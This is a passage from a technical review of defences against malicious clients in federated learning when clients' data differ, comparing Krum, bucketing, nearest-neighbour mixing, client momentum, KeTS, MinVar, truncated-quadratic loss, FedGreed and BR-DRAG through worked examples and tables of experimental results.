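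The server cannot tell these situations apart. With ten clients, f = 2, μ = 1 and a = 5, the correct answer is 1 in one situation and 0 in the other, so any answer is wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them. Here ζ² = 5, and the formula gives 0.25, the square of 0.5. Collecting more gradients or training for longer does not help.

The bound applies to servers that have no other way of telling which clients are honest. It is also a worst case, and it relies on honest clients still disagreeing when their average error is at its lowest. Karimireddy and colleagues show that the error can fall to zero if the disagreement shrinks with the average gradient, so that

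average of ‖∇fᵢ − ∇f‖² ≤ B²‖∇f‖²

and B²f/n is small enough for the aggregation rule. All honest clients then share an optimum, as they would if the network were large enough to fit every client's data. In their experiments, larger networks had smaller values of B².

*Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) raises a different objection, that ζ² may be so large in practice that a bound based on it is of little use. In linear regression, for example, an input x₁, a target x₂ and a parameter θ give the squared error ½(θx₁ − x₂)², whose gradient is x₁(θx₁ − x₂). If two clients have inputs of different sizes, the difference between their gradients grows without limit as θ grows, so no finite ζ² covers every θ. The paper instead assumes that the disagreement is at most a constant plus B²‖∇f‖², and obtains bounds that match its experiments more closely.

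The impossibility result does not explain much of the error that Krum's guarantee allows. Allouah and colleagues prove that training with an (f, κ)-robust rule and exact gradients reduces the squared gradient to at most 4κζ² in the long run. For Krum, with ten clients and f = 2, κ = 8 and this upper bound is 32ζ², while the lower bound is only 0.05ζ². With no malicious clients, the lower bound is zero and plain averaging avoids this error, but Krum's upper bound is still 24ζ². These upper bounds may be far above the typical error, but the failures without an attacker still come from relying on one client, not from the impossibility result.

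### Which clients does selection exclude in practice?

When clients held similar data, Tijani and colleagues found that Krum never selected a malicious client in the 360 rounds they examined. Karimireddy and colleagues found that Krum selected a malicious client almost every time on MNIST images sorted by digit. They used 20 clients, including two or three malicious ones (their paper gives both numbers) that relabelled each digit y as 9 − y.

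The malicious clients could use the whole dataset, while each honest client had images of only one or two digits. Swapping labels in a balanced dataset keeps every class equally common, so the malicious clients' class proportions, unlike any honest client's, matched those of the whole population. By the last-layer calculation above, this would place the malicious updates near the centre early in training. An attacker with data as skewed as the honest clients' might be less effective, so this result probably overstates the danger from ordinary label flipping.

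Results at intermediate levels of skew are harder to interpret because the scales used for skew can be misleading. One scale sorts the images by class, cuts them into slices and deals the slices out to clients at random, with 0% meaning one slice per client and 100% meaning one slice per image. With 60,000 images and 100 clients, a setting of 20% produces about 12,000 slices of five images. Each client gets about 120 slices, so the share of a class that makes up 10% of the data typically varies by less than three percentage points between clients. A curve on this scale that drops sharply at 0% and is flat from 20% upwards therefore gives almost no information about moderate skew.

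In small federations, Krum may depend on the same client throughout training. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) tested it with four clients and f = 1. Blanchard and colleagues' proof does not cover this case, in which each client's score is its squared distance to its nearest peer. Krum reduced a backdoor's success rate about fifteenfold, and to zero in two of five runs, but its results under untargeted attacks varied widely between runs. The paper explains that Krum uses one client's whole update per round and tends to choose the same client throughout a run, whatever the attack. The model's quality then depends on which client is chosen, and the other honest clients contribute little.

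Clients with rare examples are especially likely to lose influence. *Attack of the Tails* (2020) studies backdoors built from inputs that rarely occur in the training data, and finds that Krum and Multi-Krum tend to reject unfamiliar information from both malicious and honest clients. In its fairness test, Krum rejected an honest client. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) had already objected that such rules discard many honest updates and make the model much less accurate even without an attack. It also points out that plain averaging is meant to let a client with different data move the shared model towards a different solution, but distance-based selection removes that influence along with the attacker's.

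Overall accuracy can hide the effect of rejecting honest clients. If a class makes up 2% of the test images and only rejected clients hold examples of it, a model that never recognises it loses just two percentage points of accuracy. Detecting the problem requires measuring accuracy for each class and recording how often the server rejects each client. If the server keeps only n − f clients, raising f to be safer makes such exclusions more likely.

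## Which changes help when clients' data differ?

The server cannot always tell from one round's uploads whether a distant client is malicious or has unusual data. Researchers have tried averaging clients' uploads before ranking them, tracking each client over many rounds, reducing a distant client's weight instead of rejecting it, and giving the server its own data. Each change adds an assumption, and several still give honest clients with rare data no influence.

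### Averaging before ranking

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proposed bucketing in 2020, together with the mimic attack. The server shuffles the clients, divides them into buckets of s clients, averages each bucket and applies the usual rule to the averages. An average of clients with different data usually represents the population better than any one of them. In the example of eleven clients that send −1 or +1, a random pair contains one of each 55% of the time and then averages to 0. With five pairs and one client left over, selection by total distance picks 0 in about 85% of random groupings and faces a tie in the rest. Without bucketing, it always picks −1, although the true mean is −0.09.

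The drawback of bucketing is that one malicious client contaminates its whole bucket. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* that buckets of two can lower a rule's breakdown point from 0.5 to 0.25. If three of ten clients are malicious, there is a two-in-three chance that they fall into three different pairs and corrupt a majority of the five averages. Krum could not run on five averages with f = 2, because it needs more than 2f + 2 inputs. In an MNIST experiment with 20 clients, the tested rules failed with bucketing once more than four clients were malicious, but tolerated at least six without it.

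Nearest-neighbour mixing, from Allouah and colleagues, is deterministic. For every client, the server finds the n − f closest vectors, counting the client's own, and replaces the client's vector with their mean. It then applies Krum or another rule to the n mixed vectors. Any two of these means have at least n − 2f clients in common, so the mixed vectors are much more alike than the originals. If ten honest clients have similar data and f = 2, two mixed vectors differ in at most two of their eight terms, and their squared distance falls from about 2s² to at most about s²/16. The vector that Krum selects also contains less noise, because it averages eight clients' vectors.

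In the previous section's example, six honest clients were near 0, two malicious clients were at −1.5, and two honest clients with rare data were at 5 and 5.2. For any client near 0 or at −1.5, the eight nearest vectors, including its own, come from the six clients near 0 and the two malicious ones, and their mean is −0.375. For either client with rare data, the eight nearest come from the two rare-data clients and the six near 0, and their mean is 1.275.

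| Clients | Before mixing | After mixing | Total distance after mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, common data | −0.5 to 0.5 | −0.375 | 3.3 |
| Malicious | −1.5 | −0.375 | 3.3 |
| Honest, rare data | 5 and 5.2 | 1.275 | 13.2 |

Mixing shrinks the spread from 6.7 to 1.65, but a server that keeps eight clients still drops the two rare ones and gets −0.375, as it did without mixing. The rejected vectors happen to equal the honest mean. Krum does slightly worse than before, since it would have selected −0.3 from the original values. Mixing also makes selection less meaningful, because the two malicious clients contributed to every vector the server keeps here.

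### What the guarantee for mixing promises

Robustness is measured here by κ, the largest possible squared error as a multiple of the honest clients' variance. Allouah and colleagues prove that mixing turns a rule with coefficient κ into one with a coefficient of at most

8f/(n − f) × (κ + 1)

For a fixed κ, this shrinks in proportion to the malicious share. The limit on the squared gradient after long training, 4κζ², then shrinks at the same rate as the unavoidable error, (f/n) × ζ²/4, and the paper calls the method optimal in that sense. However, when the malicious share is small, the limit for Krum with mixing is still about 900 times the unavoidable error.

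The theorem guarantees no improvement in small rounds. With one malicious client among 100, Krum's κ falls from 6.06 to 0.57. With one among ten, however, the proved limit rises slightly, from 6.75 to 6.89, and with two among ten it rises from 8 to 18. Wang and colleagues cite the general condition that the malicious share must be below κ/(8 + 9κ), which is just under 10% for Krum.

The theorem also gives no guarantee for individual clients. In the ten-client example, the squared error after mixing is 2.72, or 0.55 times the honest variance, far below the limit of 18 times. Rare clients raise the variance, which raises the permitted error, so a rule can ignore a quarter of the honest clients and still satisfy the guarantee.

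### What mixing achieves in experiments

The measured improvement is much larger than expected from the theorem. Allouah and colleagues trained on MNIST with 17 clients, four of them malicious, and strong label skew (Dirichlet α = 0.1). They ran five attacks: small shifts, reversed gradients, sign flipping, label flipping and the mimic attack. The table shows each method's lowest accuracy across the five attacks. Training without malicious clients reached 98.0%.

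| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

Under label flipping alone, mixing raised Krum's accuracy from 12.8% to 93.1%. Bucketing helped three rules but made the geometric median worse. Bucketing gave identical results for the last two rules, presumably because pairing 17 clients produces nine averages, and trimming four from each end leaves only the median. Each figure is the highest accuracy reached at any point in the run, so the final models may be less accurate.

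Mixing fails when the skew is extreme and many clients are malicious. Wang and colleagues sort a fraction ρ of the training data by label before dividing it among clients and distribute the rest at random, so a higher ρ means more skew. With six of 20 clients malicious, mixing improved several rules up to ρ = 0.6, but those rules failed above 0.8. When skew is that high, an honest client has few peers with similar data, so its n − f neighbours are more likely to include malicious clients.

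### Averaging each client over time

Both experiments also used client momentum, so their results do not show what mixing achieves alone. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, introduced it against attacks that repeat a small shift in every round. Each client sends a running average of its gradients:

mₜ = βmₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)gₜ

This average partly cancels independent noise, whose variance settles at (1 − β)/(1 + β) times the original, or 1/19 for β = 0.9. A shift that stays the same every round keeps its full size. In the noise model, the largest shift with which two colluders among ten clients can still rank first under Krum therefore falls from 1.18s to 0.27s.

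Karimireddy and colleagues prove that some use of history is necessary. They consider any algorithm whose result would stay the same if the server shuffled the clients' names in every round, as it would for Krum, the median and every other rule that looks at one round at a time. Provided there are enough clients, some problem exists on which such an algorithm ends with an expected error of order

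(f/n) × σ²/μ

where σ² is the gradient noise and μ is the minimum curvature of the error function. More rounds do not remove this error. The proof relies on shifts small enough to hide in the noise of honest gradients. It would apply to every algorithm, including those with momentum, if different clients could be malicious in each round. The defence therefore needs stable identities, for which Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance.

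Averaging over time should also reduce a bias that appears when honest gradients have a skewed distribution, because sums of many such gradients are more symmetric. For example, if the gradients follow the density 3/x⁴ for x ≥ 1, their mean is 1.5 but their median is 1.26, so a rule that favors values near the median converges to the wrong value no matter how many honest clients take part.

But momentum does not make clients' data more alike, and the paper's analysis assumes identically distributed data. A rare client's expected update differs from the others in every round, much like a malicious shift. Suppose its expected update lies 0.5s from the one the other honest clients share. The expected squared distance between its update and one of theirs is then 2.25s², only 12.5% more than the 2s² between two of theirs. With β = 0.9, momentum reduces the noise, and the rare client's squared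 distance becomes 3.4 times the others'. Momentum alone would make a distance ranking more likely to reject the rare client.

In large federations, an average over a client's past gradients can also be out of date. If the server draws ten of 100 clients per round, a client takes part about once in ten rounds, so an average over its last ten contributions includes gradients from about a hundred rounds ago.

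### Comparing each client with its own past

An honest client with unusual data may be far from its peers but close to its own previous update. Gangwal, Conti and Pauselli (2025), in *KeTS*, build a defence on this idea. Every client starts with a trust score of 1. In each round, the server compares the client's update uₜ with its previous one and computes

d = (1 − cos θ) + ‖uₜ − uₜ₋₁‖

where θ is the angle between the two updates. It then subtracts 0.1 × d from the trust score. If the cosine is negative, the score drops straight to zero and the server never draws that client again. Finally, the server estimates the density of the trust scores, looks for the last dip before 1, and averages only the clients above it. It needs neither f nor any comparison between clients' parameters.

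Gangwal and colleagues tested KeTS with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, on moderately skewed data (Dirichlet α = 0.5). They drew 80 clients per round. Under six attacks, including versions of Min-Max and Min-Sum, accuracy stayed above 82% on MNIST and 60% on Fashion-MNIST. Plain averaging without an attack reached 83.8% and 61.3%. Averaged over the attacks, KeTS beat the best competing defence by more than 24% on MNIST and 14% on Fashion-MNIST. Its accuracy hardly changed with the degree of skew.

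The attacks were designed against other rules and recompute the malicious update in every round, so its direction changes. An attacker who knows this defence could send the same harmful update every time. The cosine would then be 1 and the distance zero, so the malicious client would keep a perfect score. Honest clients' scores can only fall, so the last dip might separate the malicious clients at 1 from all the honest ones below, and the server would keep the wrong group. Gangwal and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness, which is that clients that train on poisoned data behave consistently and look honest. They suggest adding a median or trimmed mean, but those rules bring back the problem with unusual data.

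Permanent removal can also exclude honest clients. A client whose consecutive updates have a cosine of 0.9 and lie 0.1 apart loses 0.02 of its trust score per round and reaches zero after 50 rounds. Near convergence, noise dominates the updates and the cosine can easily turn negative. The experiments stopped after 50 rounds, with MNIST accuracy well below the 98% that other networks reach, so honest clients' updates probably still pointed in much the same direction from one round to the next.

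### Smaller weights for distant clients

Instead of rejecting outliers, the server can reduce their influence. In Xu and Shu (2024), in *Defending against model poisoning attack in federated learning*, a method called MinVar gives each update uᵢ a weight hᵢ. The weights are non-negative and add up to one, and the server chooses them to minimise

Σ ‖hᵢuᵢ − c‖² + λ‖h‖²

where c is the mean of the n weighted updates hᵢuᵢ. The second term, whose strength λ the operator sets, keeps one client from taking all the weight. The new update is the sum of the weighted updates. No value of f is needed, although Xu and Shu assume that malicious clients are a minority.

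The formula mainly penalises length. Expanding the square gives

Σ hᵢ²‖uᵢ‖² − (1/n)‖Σ hᵢuᵢ‖²

If λ is small and the updates are almost perpendicular, as they are when noise dominates, the best weights are proportional to 1/‖uᵢ‖². An honest client whose rare data make its update three times as long then gets a ninth of the usual weight. That client keeps some influence, as the method is designed to ensure, but a malicious client can gain weight by sending a short update. In the noise model with g close to zero, a malicious shift of 0.2s gets at least 25 times the weight of an honest update. Baruch and colleagues found that shifts this small were enough to plant a backdoor.

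Xu and Shu tested MinVar with 10 to 20 clients, Dirichlet 0.5 skew, and attacks that shifted each parameter by a multiple of its standard deviation. In most tests, MinVar kept accuracy near 95% on MNIST and 60% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was lower at shifts of one or two standard deviations when almost half the clients were malicious, as expected from the calculation above. With one malicious client, MinVar beat Bulyan by up to 56% on MNIST. The comparisons with several malicious clients are less informative because they all used more malicious clients than Bulyan can handle. With 20 clients, for example, Bulyan can handle four, and the tests used five and nine.

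Solving for the weights in every round takes time, so Xu and Shu use a random sample of the parameters. A 10% sample gave nearly the same weights and cut the time in proportion. The expanded formula depends only on the updates' lengths and inner products, so the server can also save time by computing those once and then solving a problem with just n unknowns.

### Limiting a client's pull or cutting it off

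Centered clipping, which Karimireddy and colleagues introduced in the same paper as client momentum, limits how far each client can move the result. The server starts from a guess v, shortens any difference xᵢ − v longer than a threshold τ to length τ, and then moves v by the average of the differences. It can repeat these steps. A distant client still contributes a difference of length τ to the average, so both honest clients with rare data and malicious clients keep some influence.

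Wang and colleagues show that this is equivalent to minimising the Huber loss, a standard function that grows quadratically up to τ and linearly beyond it. They criticise it for being biased whenever honest data differ, even if v starts at the honest mean. By their formula, if all malicious clients pull in the same direction, the squared error is f/(n − 2f) times the honest variance, as long as f/n is not too large. This factor is 1/3 with two malicious clients out of ten. It equals the smallest κ any rule can have, so the bias is no worse than the worst case every rule must allow. A rule can still do better when the malicious clients are easy to recognise.

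Their alternative replaces the linear part with a constant, which gives the truncated-quadratic loss:

- x²/2 for a distance x up to τ
- τ²/2 for any greater distance

A client beyond τ has no pull at all. This is closer to selection than to reduced weighting, except that the server repeats the calculation as v moves, and a client excluded in one step can return in the next. Wang and colleagues set

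τ² = ((n − f)/f) × (‖v − x̄‖² + V)

where x̄ is the honest mean and V the honest variance. The server knows neither, so it estimates the mean by the coordinate-wise median and V from the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of a value from the median.

These estimates describe the majority. In the ten-client example, the median is 0 and the median absolute deviation is 0.5, so τ is 1 if v starts at the median. The six common clients lie within that distance, but the two malicious and two rare clients do not. The result is 0, which is better than −0.375 but still gives the rare data no influence. Centered clipping with the same threshold also returns 0, because the clipped contributions of the two rare clients cancel those of the two malicious ones.

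The experiments show a large advantage under the worst of six attacks. Each figure is the lowest accuracy across the six attacks. The MNIST columns use 20 clients, six of them malicious, and the CIFAR-10 column uses 25, with four malicious.

| Rule | MNIST, ρ = 0.5 | MNIST, ρ = 0.7 | CIFAR-10, ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 50.3% | 10.2% | 39.9% |
| Geometric median | 9.6% | 9.4% | 53.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 86.8% | 9.2% | 51.2% |
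| Trimmed mean | 75.4% | 10.3% | 46.8% |
| Huber loss | 9.8% | 9.8% | 42.2% |
| Truncated-quadratic loss | 93.4% | 92.1% | 68.2% |

Much of this advantage comes from bit-flipping and from an inner-product attack scaled up so that the malicious vectors are longer than the honest ones, which favors a rule that discards outliers. Without these two attacks, the lowest accuracy on MNIST at ρ = 0.7 is 92.1% for the truncated-quadratic loss and 91.2% for the Huber loss. The Huber loss was usually slightly better against small shifts and the mimic attack.

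The new rule has a better proved guarantee than Krum when few clients are malicious, but a much worse one when nearly half are. With ten clients and f = 2, its κ is 4, compared with 8 for Krum (lower is better). At f = 4, its κ is 79, compared with 18 for Krum. The proof assumes that the server uses the true variance to set τ. In practice, overestimating f by setting it to the largest whole number below n/2 gave accuracy comparable to using the correct number.

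### What trusted data changes

All the changes so far use only what clients send. Comparing model outputs, as Tijani and colleagues do, also relies only on what clients send, because it still ranks clients by their distance from each other. If the server has examples that no attacker could have altered, it can test whether a model works, which removes the ambiguity behind the impossibility result. In the ten-client example, the server could not tell whether the honest mean was 1.275 or −0.375. With a representative sample of the honest clients' data, it could check which value gives the lower error, even if most clients were malicious.

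Kritharakis, Makris and colleagues (2025), in *FedGreed*, use such data to rank clients by loss, the training error measured on the server's examples.

1. The server evaluates all n uploaded models and sorts them from lowest to highest loss.
2. It starts with the best model.
3. It adds the next model to the average if this lowers the loss, and stops the first time it does not.

With ten clients, this requires at most 19 loss evaluations per round and doesn't require a value for f. The resulting model performs at least as well on the server's data as the best honest client's model, so one honest client is enough in principle.

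*Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) instead splits the losses into a low and a high group with 2-means clustering, which assigns each value to the nearer of two group averages. The server averages the models in the low group. The method always forms two groups, so it discards some honest clients even when no client is malicious. The paper claims that the number of malicious clients need not be known, but *FedGreed* notes that the theoretical guarantee for clustering requires a known minimum number of honest clients.

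Neither method selects the rare clients in the ten-client example, even with perfect server data. Suppose the server's loss is the squared distance from the honest mean, 1.275. The best individual model is 0.5, and FedGreed stops there because adding the model at 0.3 would make the average worse. Clustering does worse than FedGreed, giving −0.375 again. The rare clients' losses are 13.9 and 15.4, while the malicious clients' are 7.7, so the low-loss group includes both malicious clients and neither rare one. A model trained only on rare data performs badly on the whole population, although averaging it with the other honest models would help.

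Mixing could solve this particular problem. It leaves only two candidates, −0.375 and 1.275, and the server would use its data to pick the second, which equals the honest mean. The distance ranking rejected that candidate because only two clients supported it.

### Where a loss ranking fails

*FedGreed* reports experiments with ten clients and strongly skewed data (Dirichlet α = 0.1). The attack began in round 10 of 50, and the table gives the average accuracy from then on.

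| Data and attack | FedGreed, 3 malicious | Multi-Krum, 3 malicious | FedGreed, 5 malicious | Multi-Krum, 5 malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, label flipping | 95.8% | 59.4% | 94.2% | 40.5% |
| MNIST, random noise | 95.5% | 92.3% | 93.6% | 83.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, label flipping | 77.8% | 59.8% | 72.4% | 43.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, random noise | 19.4% | 79.8% | 11.7% | 71.9% |
| CIFAR-10, label flipping | 43.5% | 23.2% | 37.6% | 20.7% |
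| CIFAR-10, random noise | 10.2% | 23.8% | 10.1% | 16.2% |

FedGreed did much better against label flipping. With milder skew (α = 1), it reached 96.8% on MNIST even when eight of ten clients flipped labels. But it failed on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 when attackers added noise. Kritharakis and colleagues explain that under strong skew, an honest client's model can do so badly on the server's balanced data that a noisy model scores just as well. The noise moves every parameter, so this attack is easy to detect by distance. A server could first remove gross outliers by distance, then rank the remaining clients by loss.

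The loss ranking can also miss backdoor attacks, which are not among the attacks tested. A backdoored model classifies ordinary images correctly, so its loss on clean server data can be as low as that of an honest client's model.

Trusted data are also hard to obtain. Kritharakis and colleagues say a server may have them if it collected data before the federation began or if an honest participant acts as the server. A hospital that coordinates training could use its own records, but they may not resemble those of the other hospitals. Xu and Shu object that nobody may know the distribution of all clients' data, which makes it difficult to collect a matching sample. In the *FedGreed* experiments, the server had half of each standard test set, or 5,000 labelled images, roughly as many as an average client had.

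Gangwal and colleagues measured how many examples FLTrust, a similar defence, needs. FLTrust trains a reference update on server data, ignores clients whose updates point away from it, and weights the others by their cosine similarity to it. In their setting, it needed more than 2,000 examples to match KeTS, over three times as many as a client had. They consider this infeasible for most servers, since taking the examples from clients would defeat the purpose of federated learning.

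### Turning updates towards a reference

Server data can also correct updates without rejecting anyone. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, first define a method for honest clients called DRAG. Its reference direction r is a running average of earlier global updates. A client whose update u makes an angle θ with r computes its divergence

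λ = c(1 − cos θ)

with c between 0 and 1, and sends

(1 − λ)u + λ(‖u‖/‖r‖)r

With c = 0.5, an update perpendicular to r becomes the average of itself and a vector of the same length in the direction of r. An update pointing opposite to r becomes one pointing in the direction of r.

DRAG itself does not protect against malicious clients, because they can skip the correction and may already have influenced past global updates. A second version, BR-DRAG, computes the reference from a vetted dataset on the server and also rescales the updates.

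The formula shows why a trusted reference helps. After the correction, the part of the update along r has length

‖u‖ × (cos θ + c(1 − cos θ)²)

For c = 0.5 this is at least half of ‖u‖ at every angle, and it is never negative when c is at least 0.25. A malicious client can then no longer reverse the step, although it can still add something harmful at right angles to r. An honest client with rare data keeps part of its perpendicular component for the same reason. The server treats the two clients the same way if their updates make the same angle with r, so it still cannot tell them apart. A larger c gives more protection but removes more of the rare information.

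Xiao and colleagues prove convergence when clients' data differ and only some clients take part in each round. They report that BR-DRAG performed better than FLTrust and the geometric median under severe data skew and large shares of malicious clients on EMNIST (handwritten characters), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

### The remedies side by side

The results in this table come from different networks, attacks and kinds of skew, so they do not show which method is best.

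| Remedy | Added assumption | Needs f? | Extra work per round | Result under skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bucketing | With pairs, fewer than a quarter of clients are malicious | If the later rule does | One random grouping | Krum: 36% under the worst of five attacks (MNIST, 17 clients) |
| Nearest-neighbour mixing | Honest clients have enough similar peers | Yes | All pairwise distances and n averages | Krum: 70% in the same test |
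| Client momentum | The same clients stay malicious | If the later rule does | Each client stores one vector | Used in both mixing experiments, not isolated |
| KeTS | Malicious updates change direction between rounds | No | The server stores each client's last update | Above 82% under six attacks (MNIST, 100 clients) |
| MinVar | Malicious updates are longer than honest ones | No | One optimisation problem | About 95% in most tests (MNIST, 10 to 20 clients) |
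| Truncated-quadratic loss | The majority's spread reflects all honest clients | Yes, or an upper estimate | Medians and ten passes over the updates | 92% under the worst of six attacks (MNIST, 20 clients, ρ = 0.7) |
| FedGreed | Representative trusted data | No | Up to 2n − 1 loss evaluations | 96% with label flipping on MNIST, 10% with noise on CIFAR-10 (3 of 10 malicious) |
| Loss-based clustering | Representative trusted data and similar client data | Not to run, but its guarantee needs a minimum number of honest clients | n loss evaluations | Designed for similar data |
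| BR-DRAG | Representative trusted data | No | A reference update from server data | Reported to beat FLTrust under severe skew |
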